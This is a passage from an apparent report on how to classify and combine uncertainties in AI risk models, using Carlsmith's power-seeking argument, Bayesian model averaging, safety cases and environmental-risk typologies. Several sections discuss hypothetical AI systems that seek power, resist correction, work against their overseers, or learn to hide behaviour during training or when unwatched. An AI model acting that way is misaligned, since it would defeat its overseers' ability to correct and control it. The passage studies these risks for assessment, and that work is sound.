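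The translation fails for a reader who rejects the chain altogether. One reviewer objected that the report asks how a catastrophe might happen when it should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems. If many companies and governments can build them, avoiding one disaster is not enough. Soares gives an example of an argument that starts from survival. Suppose humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%, and so the risk at 77.5%. (He stresses that these are not his own figures.)

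*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models of catastrophe, which require several conditions to be true together, from disjunctive models, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Someone with a disjunctive model could still fill in the six credences, but the numbers would not explain her view. Her disagreement with the report is between-model, but the matrix would put it in the structure row, next to much smaller doubts such as whether premises 4 and 5 should be one premise.

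### Do long chains lower the answer?

Soares also thinks the six-part structure pushes the estimate down, a problem he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to sound reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities. If they give about 50% to each of *n* premises, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six premises give about 1.6%, and three give about 12.5%. The report's 5% is between the two, so he worries that it mostly reflects the method.

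As with the steps of a cyberattack, people may also fail to allow for what the earlier premises imply about the later ones. To estimate premise 5, someone has to suppose that developers have deployed misaligned systems and that these have already done huge damage, which should make her more pessimistic about how well the world handles AI. For example, she might think the world is equally likely to respond competently or badly. If it responds competently, premise 4 has a probability of 0.3 and premise 5 has 0.1. If it responds badly, both have 0.9. The average for premise 5 is 0.5. But if premise 4 is true, the world is probably one that responds badly, so the correct figure for premise 5 is 0.7. If she uses 0.5 anyway, her overall probability will be too low by more than a quarter.

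Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns that readers may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that the number of premises may affect the result, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For this last reason, he calls his estimate a lower bound and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. The shorter version was partly an attempt to check for bias, but it is a weak check because he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions.

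He also defended the method. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go right for it to be true. His reply to Soares gives an extreme example where anyone estimating the probability ought to multiply: being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. In his view, arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, and a good formulation divides them accordingly. If an underlying factor links several premises, the author should make it a separate premise. In the earlier AI example, that would mean asking directly how well the world will respond to AI.

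The evidence gives the objection some support. When Soares quickly put numbers on the six-premise version, he got 69%, lower than his 77% for three premises. The superforecasters' median credences multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Neither comparison is a controlled test. A better test would give the three-premise and six-premise versions to separate groups at random, and ask a third group only for the overall probability.

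If the objection is right, it is hard to record in the matrix, because the errors are in the parameters but the structure causes them. A reader who examined the credences one at a time might find each of them reasonable.

### Objections to arguments

Philosophers have a way of classifying doubts about an argument that does not require anyone to treat it as a model. Suppose an official in the dike town argues that the river has not come over the dike in 50 years of records, so the dike is safe. Someone can object in three places:

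- *To the premise.* The records are incomplete, and the river did come over in one of the missing years.
- *To the conclusion.* An engineer has just found water seeping under the dike, so it is unsafe whatever the records show.
- *To the step between them.* A dam upstream held back high water for most of those 50 years, and its owner has since removed it. The records may be perfect, but they no longer tell us much about the future.

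In the philosopher John Pollock's terms, a *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, and an *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. The engineer's discovery rebuts the official's argument, and the news about the dam undercuts it. The dike might still be safe without the dam, but the official would need some other reason to think so.

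All three kinds of objection apply to the power-seeking argument. Someone who thinks companies can do most of the work with narrow tools that do not plan objects to premise 2. Carlsmith himself raises a doubt about the conclusion when he says that detailed visions of the future "of this type" generally turn out to be wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues already concerned about AI, which may have distorted his credences. This objection is undercutting, because it gives a reason to trust the credences less but does not show that the risk is low. The multi-stage objection is also undercutting, because it concerns how six credences are combined into a total.

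This classification requires less of people than the matrix does, because the argument has to be written down but they do not have to accept it. Soares thinks the estimate is far too low and the superforecasters think it is too high, but they can all say which part of the argument they object to.

Whether something counts as a premise or a step depends on how much the author has written down. If the author added a seventh premise, that a catastrophe requires all six of the others, an objection to the chain would become an objection to that premise. The town's analysts did something similar when they turned a doubt about seepage into a doubt about the value of *q*. But if an objector explains her reasons, readers will usually understand her under either label.

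### Power-seeking and the two views of AI

In the translated matrix, statement C (unintended power-seeking) falls under parameters, mainly as the credence in premise 4. This credence shows how confident someone is, but not why. The usual argument for C is that developers will not fully control their systems' objectives and that power is useful for almost any objective.

A critic of the first premise might say that developers can train the tendency away. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the training still works in new situations and whether systems merely learn to hide the behaviour.

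A critic of the step would accept that power is useful but doubt that a system's planning would lead it to seek power. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of squirrels, which evolved to store nuts for the winter but do not do everything else that would help them survive it. An AI system might likewise plan very well in one domain without applying the skill to its own position in the world. Soares considers this unlikely for tasks as hard as designing working nanotechnology, though he agrees that such a system would be extremely valuable if possible.

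Some researchers have tried to support the step with mathematics. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines two of these attempts, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues, and raises five challenges to theorems of this kind. Such criticism can undercut an argument even if the proof is correct, because a theorem may be true of the agents it defines and still be weak evidence about the systems companies build. Two experts who both gave premise 4 a credence of 20% might therefore need different evidence to change their minds, one about training and the other about how planning generalises.

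Statement D (whether AI is an autonomous agent or an ordinary technology) did not fit any cell in the models of cyberattack. Carlsmith treats AI as an autonomous agent before he states the first premise of the power-seeking argument. He contrasts misaligned AI with a nuclear accident, in which contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. He expects power-seeking systems to work against the people trying to stop them.

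Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology can express part of her view through the credences. She might give premise 2 a low number because she expects narrow tools to be good enough, or premise 5 because she expects institutions to react in time. But she may also think that "objectives" is a misleading word for what happens inside these systems. That would undercut the whole argument, because premises 3 to 6 all depend on that description. Carlsmith told Soares that he gives some probability to the vaguely rational-agent way of thinking about AI being "misguided somehow". A reader cannot tell how much of the 5% reflects that doubt.

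So defeaters give D a place, but that place depends on which argument comes first. The ordinary-technology view is an objection if someone starts with the power-seeking argument. If she starts instead with the argument that institutions will absorb AI as they absorbed electricity, the objection is that AI systems might resist correction. A graph containing both arguments would not have to start with either.

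### The risk if the argument is wrong

Suppose a reader decides that the power-seeking argument is badly flawed. She still does not know how high the risk is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that makes the gap explicit. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. An argument that ends in a probability supplies only P(X | A). As Ord and colleagues point out, no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument.

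Their main concern was with claims that a disaster is almost impossible. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the disaster will happen. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

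Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model based on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. They illustrate a failure of the model with the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old is an example of a failed theory. He based it on the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produced more of it. Ord and colleagues think the common division into model and parameter uncertainty is too crude because it misses failures of theory and unnoticed mistakes. The Walker matrix has a row for technical mistakes but none for background theory.

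In the power-seeking argument, the calculation is a single line, the model is the chain of premises, and the theory is that advanced AI systems pursue objectives and that power is useful for achieving them. Under this division, the multi-stage objection is about the model, while much of the dispute over D is about the theory.

To apply the formula here, we can take A to mean that the six premises divide the question sensibly and that the credences are reasonable. A cannot mean that all six premises are true, because the credences already allow for false ones. P(X | A) is then 0.05. If a reader puts P(A) at 0.6, the case where A is true contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to her P(X). The rest depends on how likely she thinks X is if A is false.

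| P(X \| not A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.77 | 0.34 |

The last row is for a reader who thinks Soares is right if the report is wrong. All four readers accept the same 5% and have the same confidence in the argument, yet their final estimates differ by a factor of eleven. They disagree about how high the risk is if the argument is wrong, which the argument doesn't estimate.

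Ord and colleagues argue that this correction matters mainly when P(X | A) is very low. For an ordinary probability, they say, it might change 10% to 10.001%. But their examples involve arguments that are very probably sound. They infer from retraction rates that a scientific paper has at least a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, which is far below 40%. When an argument is as speculative as this one, the correction can be large even if the argument's conclusion is not an extreme probability. It can also raise or lower the estimate. Almost any error in an estimate of one in a billion would mean the true risk is higher, but an error in an estimate of 5% could easily mean it is lower.

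The formula also works if A means that all six premises are true. Then P(X | A) is 1, since premise 6 is that the catastrophe happens, and P(A) is the 5% product. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for other power-seeking scenarios, which implies that P(X | not A) is about 1% to 2%. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled", but it at least gives readers a number they can dispute.

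A second argument can help if it does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for combining three arguments about black holes. The study argues that any black hole the machine made would evaporate rapidly. If that is wrong, black holes would still be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If that is wrong too, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Independent arguments about loss of control are harder to find. The three-premise and six-premise versions, for example, rest on the same ideas about objectives and power, so they would probably fail together.

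### Arguments that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test result. Touzet and colleagues note that researchers in universities and companies have recently been adapting the method to advanced AI. Safety cases matter for classifying uncertainty because they are arguments and may become the main document a regulator sees.

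Suppose a developer argues that a new AI system is too weak to give criminals much help in breaking into companies, because it failed every difficult hacking task and the tests brought out its full abilities. A reviewer can object to the premise about the results by finding a scoring error, object to the conclusion by showing that criminals are already using the system successfully, or undercut the argument by pointing out that a gang might give the system better tools than the testers did. Recording which objection she is making is more useful than noting only that the case is uncertain.

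Every extra premise in an argument for danger lowers the estimated risk, whereas every extra step in an argument for safety adds another place where the reassurance could fail. An influential safety analysis for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), put one danger below two in a billion per year, but needed about 30 steps to get there. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk itself. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the safety argument had a flaw. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, but nobody could have known that in advance.

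A developer might respond by stating a level of confidence in the argument. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that the hacking results are right and, if they are, 90% sure that the tests brought out the system's full abilities. Their confidence in the argument is then 85.5%. The remaining 14.5% is the chance that the argument fails, which a regulator could easily misread as the chance of serious harm.

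To calculate the overall risk with the formula, she also needs to know the chance of serious harm if the argument fails. Suppose the chance is 0.1% if the argument is sound. With the same safety case and the same stated confidence, the overall risk is about 0.2% if the chance is 1% when the argument fails, and 4.4% if it is 30%.

Touzet and colleagues object, on similar grounds, to using safety cases in place of risk models. A safety case does not aim to lay out all the ways harm could occur, or to estimate how likely and severe it would be. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. They also complain that research on safety cases often assumes developers should make the argument themselves, without discussing the consequences of that choice.

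The objection seems right about coverage. A developer could add a claim that the case considers every serious scenario, but the evidence for that claim would have to come from the kind of scenario building that Touzet and colleagues recommend. But risk models also depend on arguments. For example, the cyber models rely on benchmark scores, and no calculation inside the models can justify doing so. A regulator would probably want both a risk model and a safety case for the model's main assumptions.

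For AI-assisted cyberattacks, she could have both. She could use a model like those in the previous section to estimate how much damage would follow if the developer's tests had missed some of the system's abilities. For loss of control, she would have to take the corresponding figure from an argument such as Carlsmith's and ask how likely that argument is to be sound.

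## Can rival models be combined into one?

The town official's engineer puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 500, and her geologist puts it at 1 in 50. She could average their models instead of choosing between them. If the same approach worked for AI risk, a disagreement between models would become an ordinary uncertainty inside one larger model, and analysts could locate it in the Walker matrix.

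The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), explain why statisticians wanted it. Analysts typically pick one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. Averaging keeps every model on the list and weights its prediction:

p(y | D) = Σ p(y | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D)

Here y is the outcome, D is the data, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models. The weight p(Mₖ | D) is the probability that model k is the true one, given the data. For each model, the analyst multiplies the probability she gave it before seeing the data by the probability of the data under that model. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

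Suppose the official starts with equal weights on the two models, so the averaged chance of a flood is 1.1% a year. She then learns that the town has gone 50 years without a flood. The probability of that is 90% under the engineer's model and 36% under the geologist's. Her weights become 71% and 29%, and the averaged chance falls to 0.7%.

### A figure neither side holds

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 20% under one model and 0.1% under another. These figures are close to the final medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. Their average, with equal weights, is 10.05%.

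The variance of an averaged estimate has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' estimates

Both estimates are 9.95 percentage points from the average, so the variance between them is 9.95², or about 99. If the 20% estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other estimate is much more precise, the average variance within the models is only about 2. Roughly 98% of the uncertainty about the level of risk is then between the models. (The split looks very different if y is the catastrophe itself, which either happens or doesn't. Each model then leaves a lot to chance, and only 11% of the variance is between them.)

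The 10.05% average can be reasonable even though neither side believes it, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which no die can show. Someone who thinks each model is equally likely to be right should use 10.05% for many purposes, such as setting an insurance premium. But the average leaves out information she may need for other decisions.

The official cannot work out from the averaged 1.1% how much it is worth to learn which model is right. Suppose she still gives the two models equal weight and can build an underground wall that stops all seepage, at a cost of €3 million a year. If the engineer is right, the wall saves nothing. If the geologist is right, it reduces expected damage from €12 million a year to €1.2 million, a saving of €10.8 million. The average saving is €5.4 million, so building the wall brings an expected net gain of €2.4 million. But if a soil survey could first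 show who is right, she would build the wall only if the geologist was right, and her expected net gain would rise to €3.9 million. The survey is therefore worth up to €1.5 million a year.

### Where do the weights come from?

If *w* is the weight on the 20% model, the averaged risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% + 19.9% × *w*. A weight of 10% gives about 2%, and a weight of 90% gives about 18%. People who disagreed about the risk will probably disagree just as strongly about *w*.

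Data hardly help to settle such disagreements here, though they can in some fields. If the 20% risk were spread evenly over 75 years, ten years without a catastrophe would reduce *w* only from 50% to 49%. The reduction should probably be even smaller, since people who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it after much more powerful AI systems arrive.

Equal weighting is a convention. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive Checking* (2024) notes that software for model averaging typically starts without favouring any model. With equal weights, the result depends on how people count models. If the sceptics submitted two versions of their model, both giving 0.1%, the average would fall from 10.05% to 6.7%.

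The weights also depend on how vague each model is. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. If a modeller starts with a very wide prior distribution and makes it ten times wider, her estimate of the parameter hardly changes, but the probability of her model falls by a factor of about ten. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) adds that this sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulate. A model of AI risk could therefore get less weight than a more confident rival because its modeller admitted how little she knew.

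A weighted average is only one way to combine probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of their confidence counts as evidence against a catastrophe, one common rule gives a combined confidence of about 4%. If the rest is ignorance, the combined confidence is 32%. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging but multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them.

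Applied to 20% and 0.1%, three of these rules give very different answers.

| Rule | What it assumes | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | One model is right, and each is equally likely to be | 10.05% |
| Logarithmic pooling | Both sides interpret the same evidence, and deserve equal weight | 1.6% |
| Bayes' rule for independent evidence | Each side has separate evidence, and the odds were even before either had any | 0.025% |

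The highest answer is about 400 times the lowest, a wider gap than between the original estimates. The last rule is hard to defend because the two sides in the AI debate share some evidence but interpret it differently. To choose between the other two, the official would have to take a view on what kind of disagreement this is, which they hoped to avoid.

### Is the true model on the list?

The weights in Bayesian model averaging are probabilities that a model is true, so they make sense only if one of the models could be. The statisticians Bernardo and Smith distinguished three situations, which Yao and colleagues describe as follows:

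- In an *M-closed* problem, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is.
- In an *M-complete* problem, the true model exists but is not on the list. Analysts use simpler models because they are easier to calculate with or explain.
- In an *M-open* problem, analysts know that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, perhaps because it is too difficult or they lack the time or expertise.

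*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) defines the M-open case more strictly, as one where the true model "cannot be specified at all".

The town's problem is M-closed if either the engineer or the geologist must be exactly right. It is M-complete if a consultant has an accurate simulation of the dike that takes too long to run, so the province uses the simple formulas instead. It is M-open if everyone suspects that both experts are somewhat wrong but nobody can produce a better model.

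Yao and colleagues say that Bayesian model averaging suits only M-closed problems. In the other two kinds, as data accumulate, it eventually puts all the weight on the listed model closest to the truth, even if that model is poor. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% a year, and records covering 1,000 years at similar dikes show ten floods. Starting from equal weights, the official would now give the geologist's model more than 99% of the weight, and would be almost certain that the risk is 2% a year, twice the true figure.

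Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. Analysts choose the weights that make the combined forecast best predict data they left out when fitting the models. The official would give the geologist's model a weight of 44% and the engineer's 56%, which makes the combined forecast the correct 1%. The method works even if both experts are wrong, because the weights are not probabilities that either is right. But stacking requires observed outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

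AI-assisted cyberattack is probably an M-open problem, though not a severe one. Murray and colleagues know that their scenarios leave out factors such as defenders' responses, but they don't know the right equations or have the data to fill them in.

Loss of control is a clearer case. Carlsmith does not claim that his six premises describe exactly how the world works, and he allows for catastrophes that do not follow them. *AI as Normal Technology* describes how technologies spread but does not give a probability distribution for catastrophe. Both accounts could also be partly right, with AI spreading slowly through most of the economy while a few systems seek power. Nobody has a true model that these accounts simplify, so the problem is not M-complete either.

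Adding a "none of the above" model would complete the list, so the weights would cover every possibility. But calculating the average would also require the risk of catastrophe if none of the other models was right. This is the same number that remains unknown when an argument may be unsound.

### Mapping the disagreements

Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the rivals as special cases, but concede that this can take a great deal of work. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried something similar. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced the project as an attempt to map the hypotheses and "cruxes" (points on which wider disagreements depend) in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and to turn the map into software that could use probabilities. The team started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

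The project represented each disputed hypothesis as a node. An arrow from one node to another meant that learning about the first should change someone's probability for the second, whether or not one caused the other. For example, one node was whether high-level machine intelligence would behave like an agent, which affected whether it would try to improve itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed was also disputed, and this affected how suddenly AI might become more capable.

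The map therefore treats part of statement D, on whether AI is better analysed as an agent or an ordinary technology, as a variable. Someone who expects AI systems not to behave like agents can give that variable a low probability without rejecting the map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, also covers the possibilities of slower improvement and of distributed intelligence with no single agent. But the map uses a concept similar to superintelligence, so it has no obvious place for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to that concept.

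The team warned that asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive was of little use if people meant different things by the term or thought it was invalid. Before asking outside experts for numbers, the team planned to watch them sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and ask for their reasons. A sceptic and a concerned researcher might group the same cards very differently, and probabilities alone could hide that difference.

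The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as whether long-term forecasts are reliable and whether the map's structure was right. Sceptics who distrust long arguments could have expressed their doubt here, but the team would still have needed the sceptics' fallback probability to calculate a risk.

By the time of the 2022 report, the project had a detailed map and an initial software version that could accept probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, describes a demonstration that used Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view", an estimate reasoned from causes. The diagram also included "outside-view" estimates, which come from comparable cases, and a way to weight the two. This is a small model average, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about how much weight each view should get.

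Others have continued the work. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated page about the software the team used, reports that Aryeh Englander and several collaborators are trying to quantify parts of the map. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to convert written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks within minutes. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary. If it becomes reliable, analysts could compare many more arguments, but they would still have to decide whether nodes from different essays mean the same thing.

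### The case for several models

The risk modellers at the 2026 workshop saw their need for several models as an advantage. One reason Jackson and colleagues give is that different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about that threshold. If she is choosing between safeguards, she needs one that shows how each would reduce harm.

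The other reason is that analysts can compare models built on different assumptions, and perhaps average their results. Jackson and colleagues point to climate science and the study of epidemics, where researchers already combine models this way. In weather forecasting, they say, Bayesian model averaging has produced calibrated probabilities (events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time) and narrower ranges than the unweighted models.

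The comparison works only partly for AI. Stata's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*, part of the statistics program's manual, explains that models can be averaged only over a quantity that has the same interpretation in all of them. Two weather models meet this requirement when both predict tomorrow's temperature in the same city. But Murray and colleagues estimate yearly damage in dollars, while the rival proposal for cyber risk estimates the probability of crossing a threshold. Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that the 2023 forecasters would not have counted.

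Weather forecasters also find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody can yet check a climate projection for 2090, but researchers can compare the model behind it with past temperatures. They could similarly compare models of AI misuse with records of cyberattacks, but estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. For loss of control, the evidence so far barely distinguishes the models. Both sides can explain the Hugging Face break-in, for example. If both models made such an incident about equally probable, it should barely change their weights.

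Averaging helps most when the models' errors are unrelated. If ten models have equally large, unrelated errors, their average has a typical error 68% smaller than a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 9%. AI risk models may well have correlated errors, because their builders draw on the same few experts, benchmarks and arguments. Participants in the workshop also suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. If all the estimates are too low, their average will be too low as well.

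The table below applies the first two conditions to the four test statements.

| Statement | Models to combine | Do they estimate the same outcome? | Are there data to weight them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI's effect on one attack step | Different ways to divide the attack into steps | Yes, the chance that the whole attack succeeds | Some, from trials with volunteers |
| B: speed of defenders' adaptation | Fixed defences; defences that improve | Yes, yearly damage | Some, from incident records |
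| C: unintended power-seeking | Different accounts of how training shapes a system's goals | Only if they agree on what counts as power-seeking | Tests of existing systems, which may not apply to later ones |
| D: agent or ordinary technology | The two pictures of AI | Not at present | Little that favours one over the other |

### Agreement on what to do

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than accuracy. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C. A government could then choose A without settling how large the risk is.

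This would be valuable where it happens, but models with different structures can disagree about the ranking. For example, the simplified cyberattack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success. One safeguard lowers the chance to 50% at every step, and another prevents 40% of all attempts. If the steps are independent, the first safeguard reduces successful attacks by 60% and is better. If the steps are perfectly correlated, it reduces them by only 17%, and the second is better.

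The two pictures of AI are similarly hard to combine, because one favours resilience and the other puts alignment first. Their supporters may still agree on some measures, such as better incident reporting, which would help both sides find out whether they are wrong.

A ranking also does not show how much to spend. Suppose safeguard A halves the damage and costs $20 million a year. If the yearly damage is $200 million, it saves $100 million and is worth the cost. If the damage is $10 million, it saves only $5 million, less than it costs, even though it is still the most effective of the three. A regulator deciding whether a risk is tolerable also needs to know its level. Jackson and colleagues accept that she may need conservative, upper-bound estimates for a threshold, whereas rougher estimates may be enough to set priorities.

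### What can be learned from divergence?

Defenders of multiple models can answer many of these objections well, because they don't have to publish a single average. Jackson and colleagues say that when models disagree, "the divergence itself is informative", because it can identify the assumptions that matter most to the result. On this view, an analyst should investigate the gap between 20% and 0.1%, and reporting only the average of 10.05% would leave out the most useful information.

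The cyberattack example supports them. The version with independent steps gave 8%, and the version with perfectly correlated steps gave 60%. The two versions differ only in that assumption, so it must explain the gap. A security agency would know to study how success at one step is related to success at the next.

The reply is weaker when models differ in many ways at once. The forecasters in the 2023 study knew their estimates were far apart but could explain only a small part of the gap. Carlsmith's argument and *AI as Normal Technology* are also hard to compare, because they use different variables, consider different outcomes and rely on different past cases.

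Modellers could make the comparison more useful by building versions that differ in one respect. For example, two models of loss of control might differ only in whether the AI system resists correction. If the estimated risk hardly changed, that part of statement D would matter less than people think, but if it changed a great deal, researchers would have a reason to study resistance to correction before other disputed points. Modellers would have to be selective, because five yes-or-no assumptions already produce 32 possible versions, and the sceptics and the concerned would first have to agree on which five to vary.

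## Which typologies can do without a model?

Modellers can vary one assumption at a time only after people agree which assumptions matter. Some typologies require less agreement because they attach an uncertainty to something such as a stage of an assessment, a single number or a decision, rather than to part of a model. *A review of uncertainty in environmental risk* (Skinner, Rocks and Pollard, 2014) compared 30 typologies and found that they often used contradictory terms and covered different dimensions of uncertainty. None was sufficient on its own for assessing environmental risks. Most of the schemes below also come from fields other than AI, so the four test statements show how far each applies to AI risk.

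### A heading for expert judgement

The guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, stays closest to the Walker locations. It lists five places where uncertainty can arise in a study: context, data, model, expert judgement and outputs. Structure, parameters and inputs are subdivisions of "model". "Data" covers what comes directly from measurements, monitoring or surveys. "Expert judgement" covers contributions, typically qualitative or interpretative, that context, data and models do not fully cover.

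The judgement heading looks well suited to loss of control. Carlsmith gave 65% to his fourth premise, that deployed AI systems will seek power and do enormous damage. An analyst can file that number under expert judgement without deciding whether it is a parameter of a model. But PBL adds that expert judgement could also be viewed as part of a "mental model". If she takes that view, she has to move the number back under the model heading and ask again whether other experts have the same model in mind. The guidance permits both choices, so two careful analysts could file the same credence under different headings.

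The heading "expert judgement" also records where a number came from, not what it is about. The specialists who reviewed the ransomware scenario gave 50 estimates each. Nearly all of these would go under that heading, along with a philosopher's credence in power-seeking, even though researchers could check some of the ransomware estimates in a trial next month.

Statements A, on how much AI helps with one step of a cyberattack, and B, on how fast defenders adapt, belong under data if someone has measured them and under expert judgement if not. Statement C, on unintended power-seeking, is mostly expert judgement. Statement D, on whether AI is better analysed as an autonomous agent or an ordinary technology, goes under context, which includes the framing of the problem. Having a cell for D is better than having none, but two teams with incompatible pictures of AI would still produce lists that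 nobody could compare.

### Stages of an assessment

Other schemes classify the uncertainties that arise in assessors' work. *Identifying Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Assessments* examined 171 published assessments and sorted their uncertainties into seven types: data, language, system, extrapolation, variability, model and decision. Because the types come from completed assessments, they include some that a modeller might overlook, such as language uncertainty (from vague or ambiguous terms) and extrapolation uncertainty (from applying evidence gathered in one setting to another). The study also found that assessors often preferred to do nothing about an uncertainty, so better labels may not change what they do.

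*Where do uncertainties reside within environmental risk assessments?* (Skinner, Rocks and Pollard, 2016) used the seven types to study the risk that farm pesticides pose to organisms in rivers and lakes. It divided an assessment into four phases (problem formulation, exposure assessment, effects assessment and risk characterisation) and 105 tasks. For each task, an expert indicated whether it was necessary, rated the level of uncertainty from 0 to 10, chose its nature and ticked one or more of the seven types. The location of an uncertainty therefore meant a stage of the work and a type of uncertainty, and the expert could give both without seeing a formula. In nine sets of answers, the median level was highest in risk characterisation, where assessors estimate and combine the risks. Data uncertainty dominated the three earlier phases.

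The experts first did a practice exercise from an earlier study of a vaccine for farmed fish. To pass, an expert had to give an average rating of level within 50% of the earlier group's and agree with that group about the nature of the uncertainty in three out of five questions. The earlier study had not asked about location, so the exercise could not test whether experts understood the seven types in the same way. This is a serious gap, since Krayer von Krauss had concluded that his experts used the concepts of the Walker matrix inconsistently.

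Experts who use this scheme need to agree on a list of tasks, but not on how pesticides behave. Two toxicologists can agree that somebody must estimate exposure while disagreeing about how a chemical spreads. Even so, Skinner and colleagues had to revise their general list twice, after comments from 35 experts and then another 13. Specialists in AI-assisted cyberattack could probably agree on such a list, but for loss of control, the tasks themselves are in dispute. Someone who expects AI systems to resist correction would want to test whether they behave differently when nobody is watching, while someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology might think it more important to study how companies adopt it.

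Skinner's thesis, *A novel approach for identifying uncertainties within environmental risk assessments* (2012), offers some evidence on how well the scheme carries over to a new field. It pooled 19 sets of expert answers about genetically modified plants, particulate air pollution, and pesticides, and compared the pattern with results for engineered nanomaterials, where risk assessment was still emerging. The match was 90% for the nature of the uncertainties and 80% for their location, but only 55% for their level. If AI is like nanomaterials, experience from other fields could help assessors anticipate which types of uncertainty will arise in each phase of an assessment, but would be a poor guide to their level. The match for loss of control could easily be worse, because the nanomaterials study kept the same four phases, and nobody has shown that they suit an AI system that works against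 its overseers.

In this scheme, A is mainly an extrapolation problem in the effects assessment, because benchmark tests or trials with volunteers stand in for criminal gangs. B combines doubt about the system with variability, since some companies adapt much faster than others. C involves extrapolation from existing AI systems to more capable ones. It also involves language uncertainty, which has no row in the Walker matrix, because people mean different things by "power". D arises in problem formulation, where an expert might reasonably tick language, model and decision. She would learn from the scheme when the dispute matters, but little about what the two sides believe.

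The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its assessors to state in every assessment which sources of uncertainty they have identified and how these affect the conclusion. Its guidance separates uncertainty about an assessment's inputs from uncertainty about its method. Every assessment has a method, even if a panel only discusses the evidence and votes, so assessors can always make this distinction. A would usually concern inputs. B would concern inputs if the assessment includes a rate of adaptation, and method if it assumes that defences stay the same. C could concern either, depending on whether the assessors ask about power-seeking or leave it out. D would concern method, but so would a minor doubt about how the panel combined its votes.

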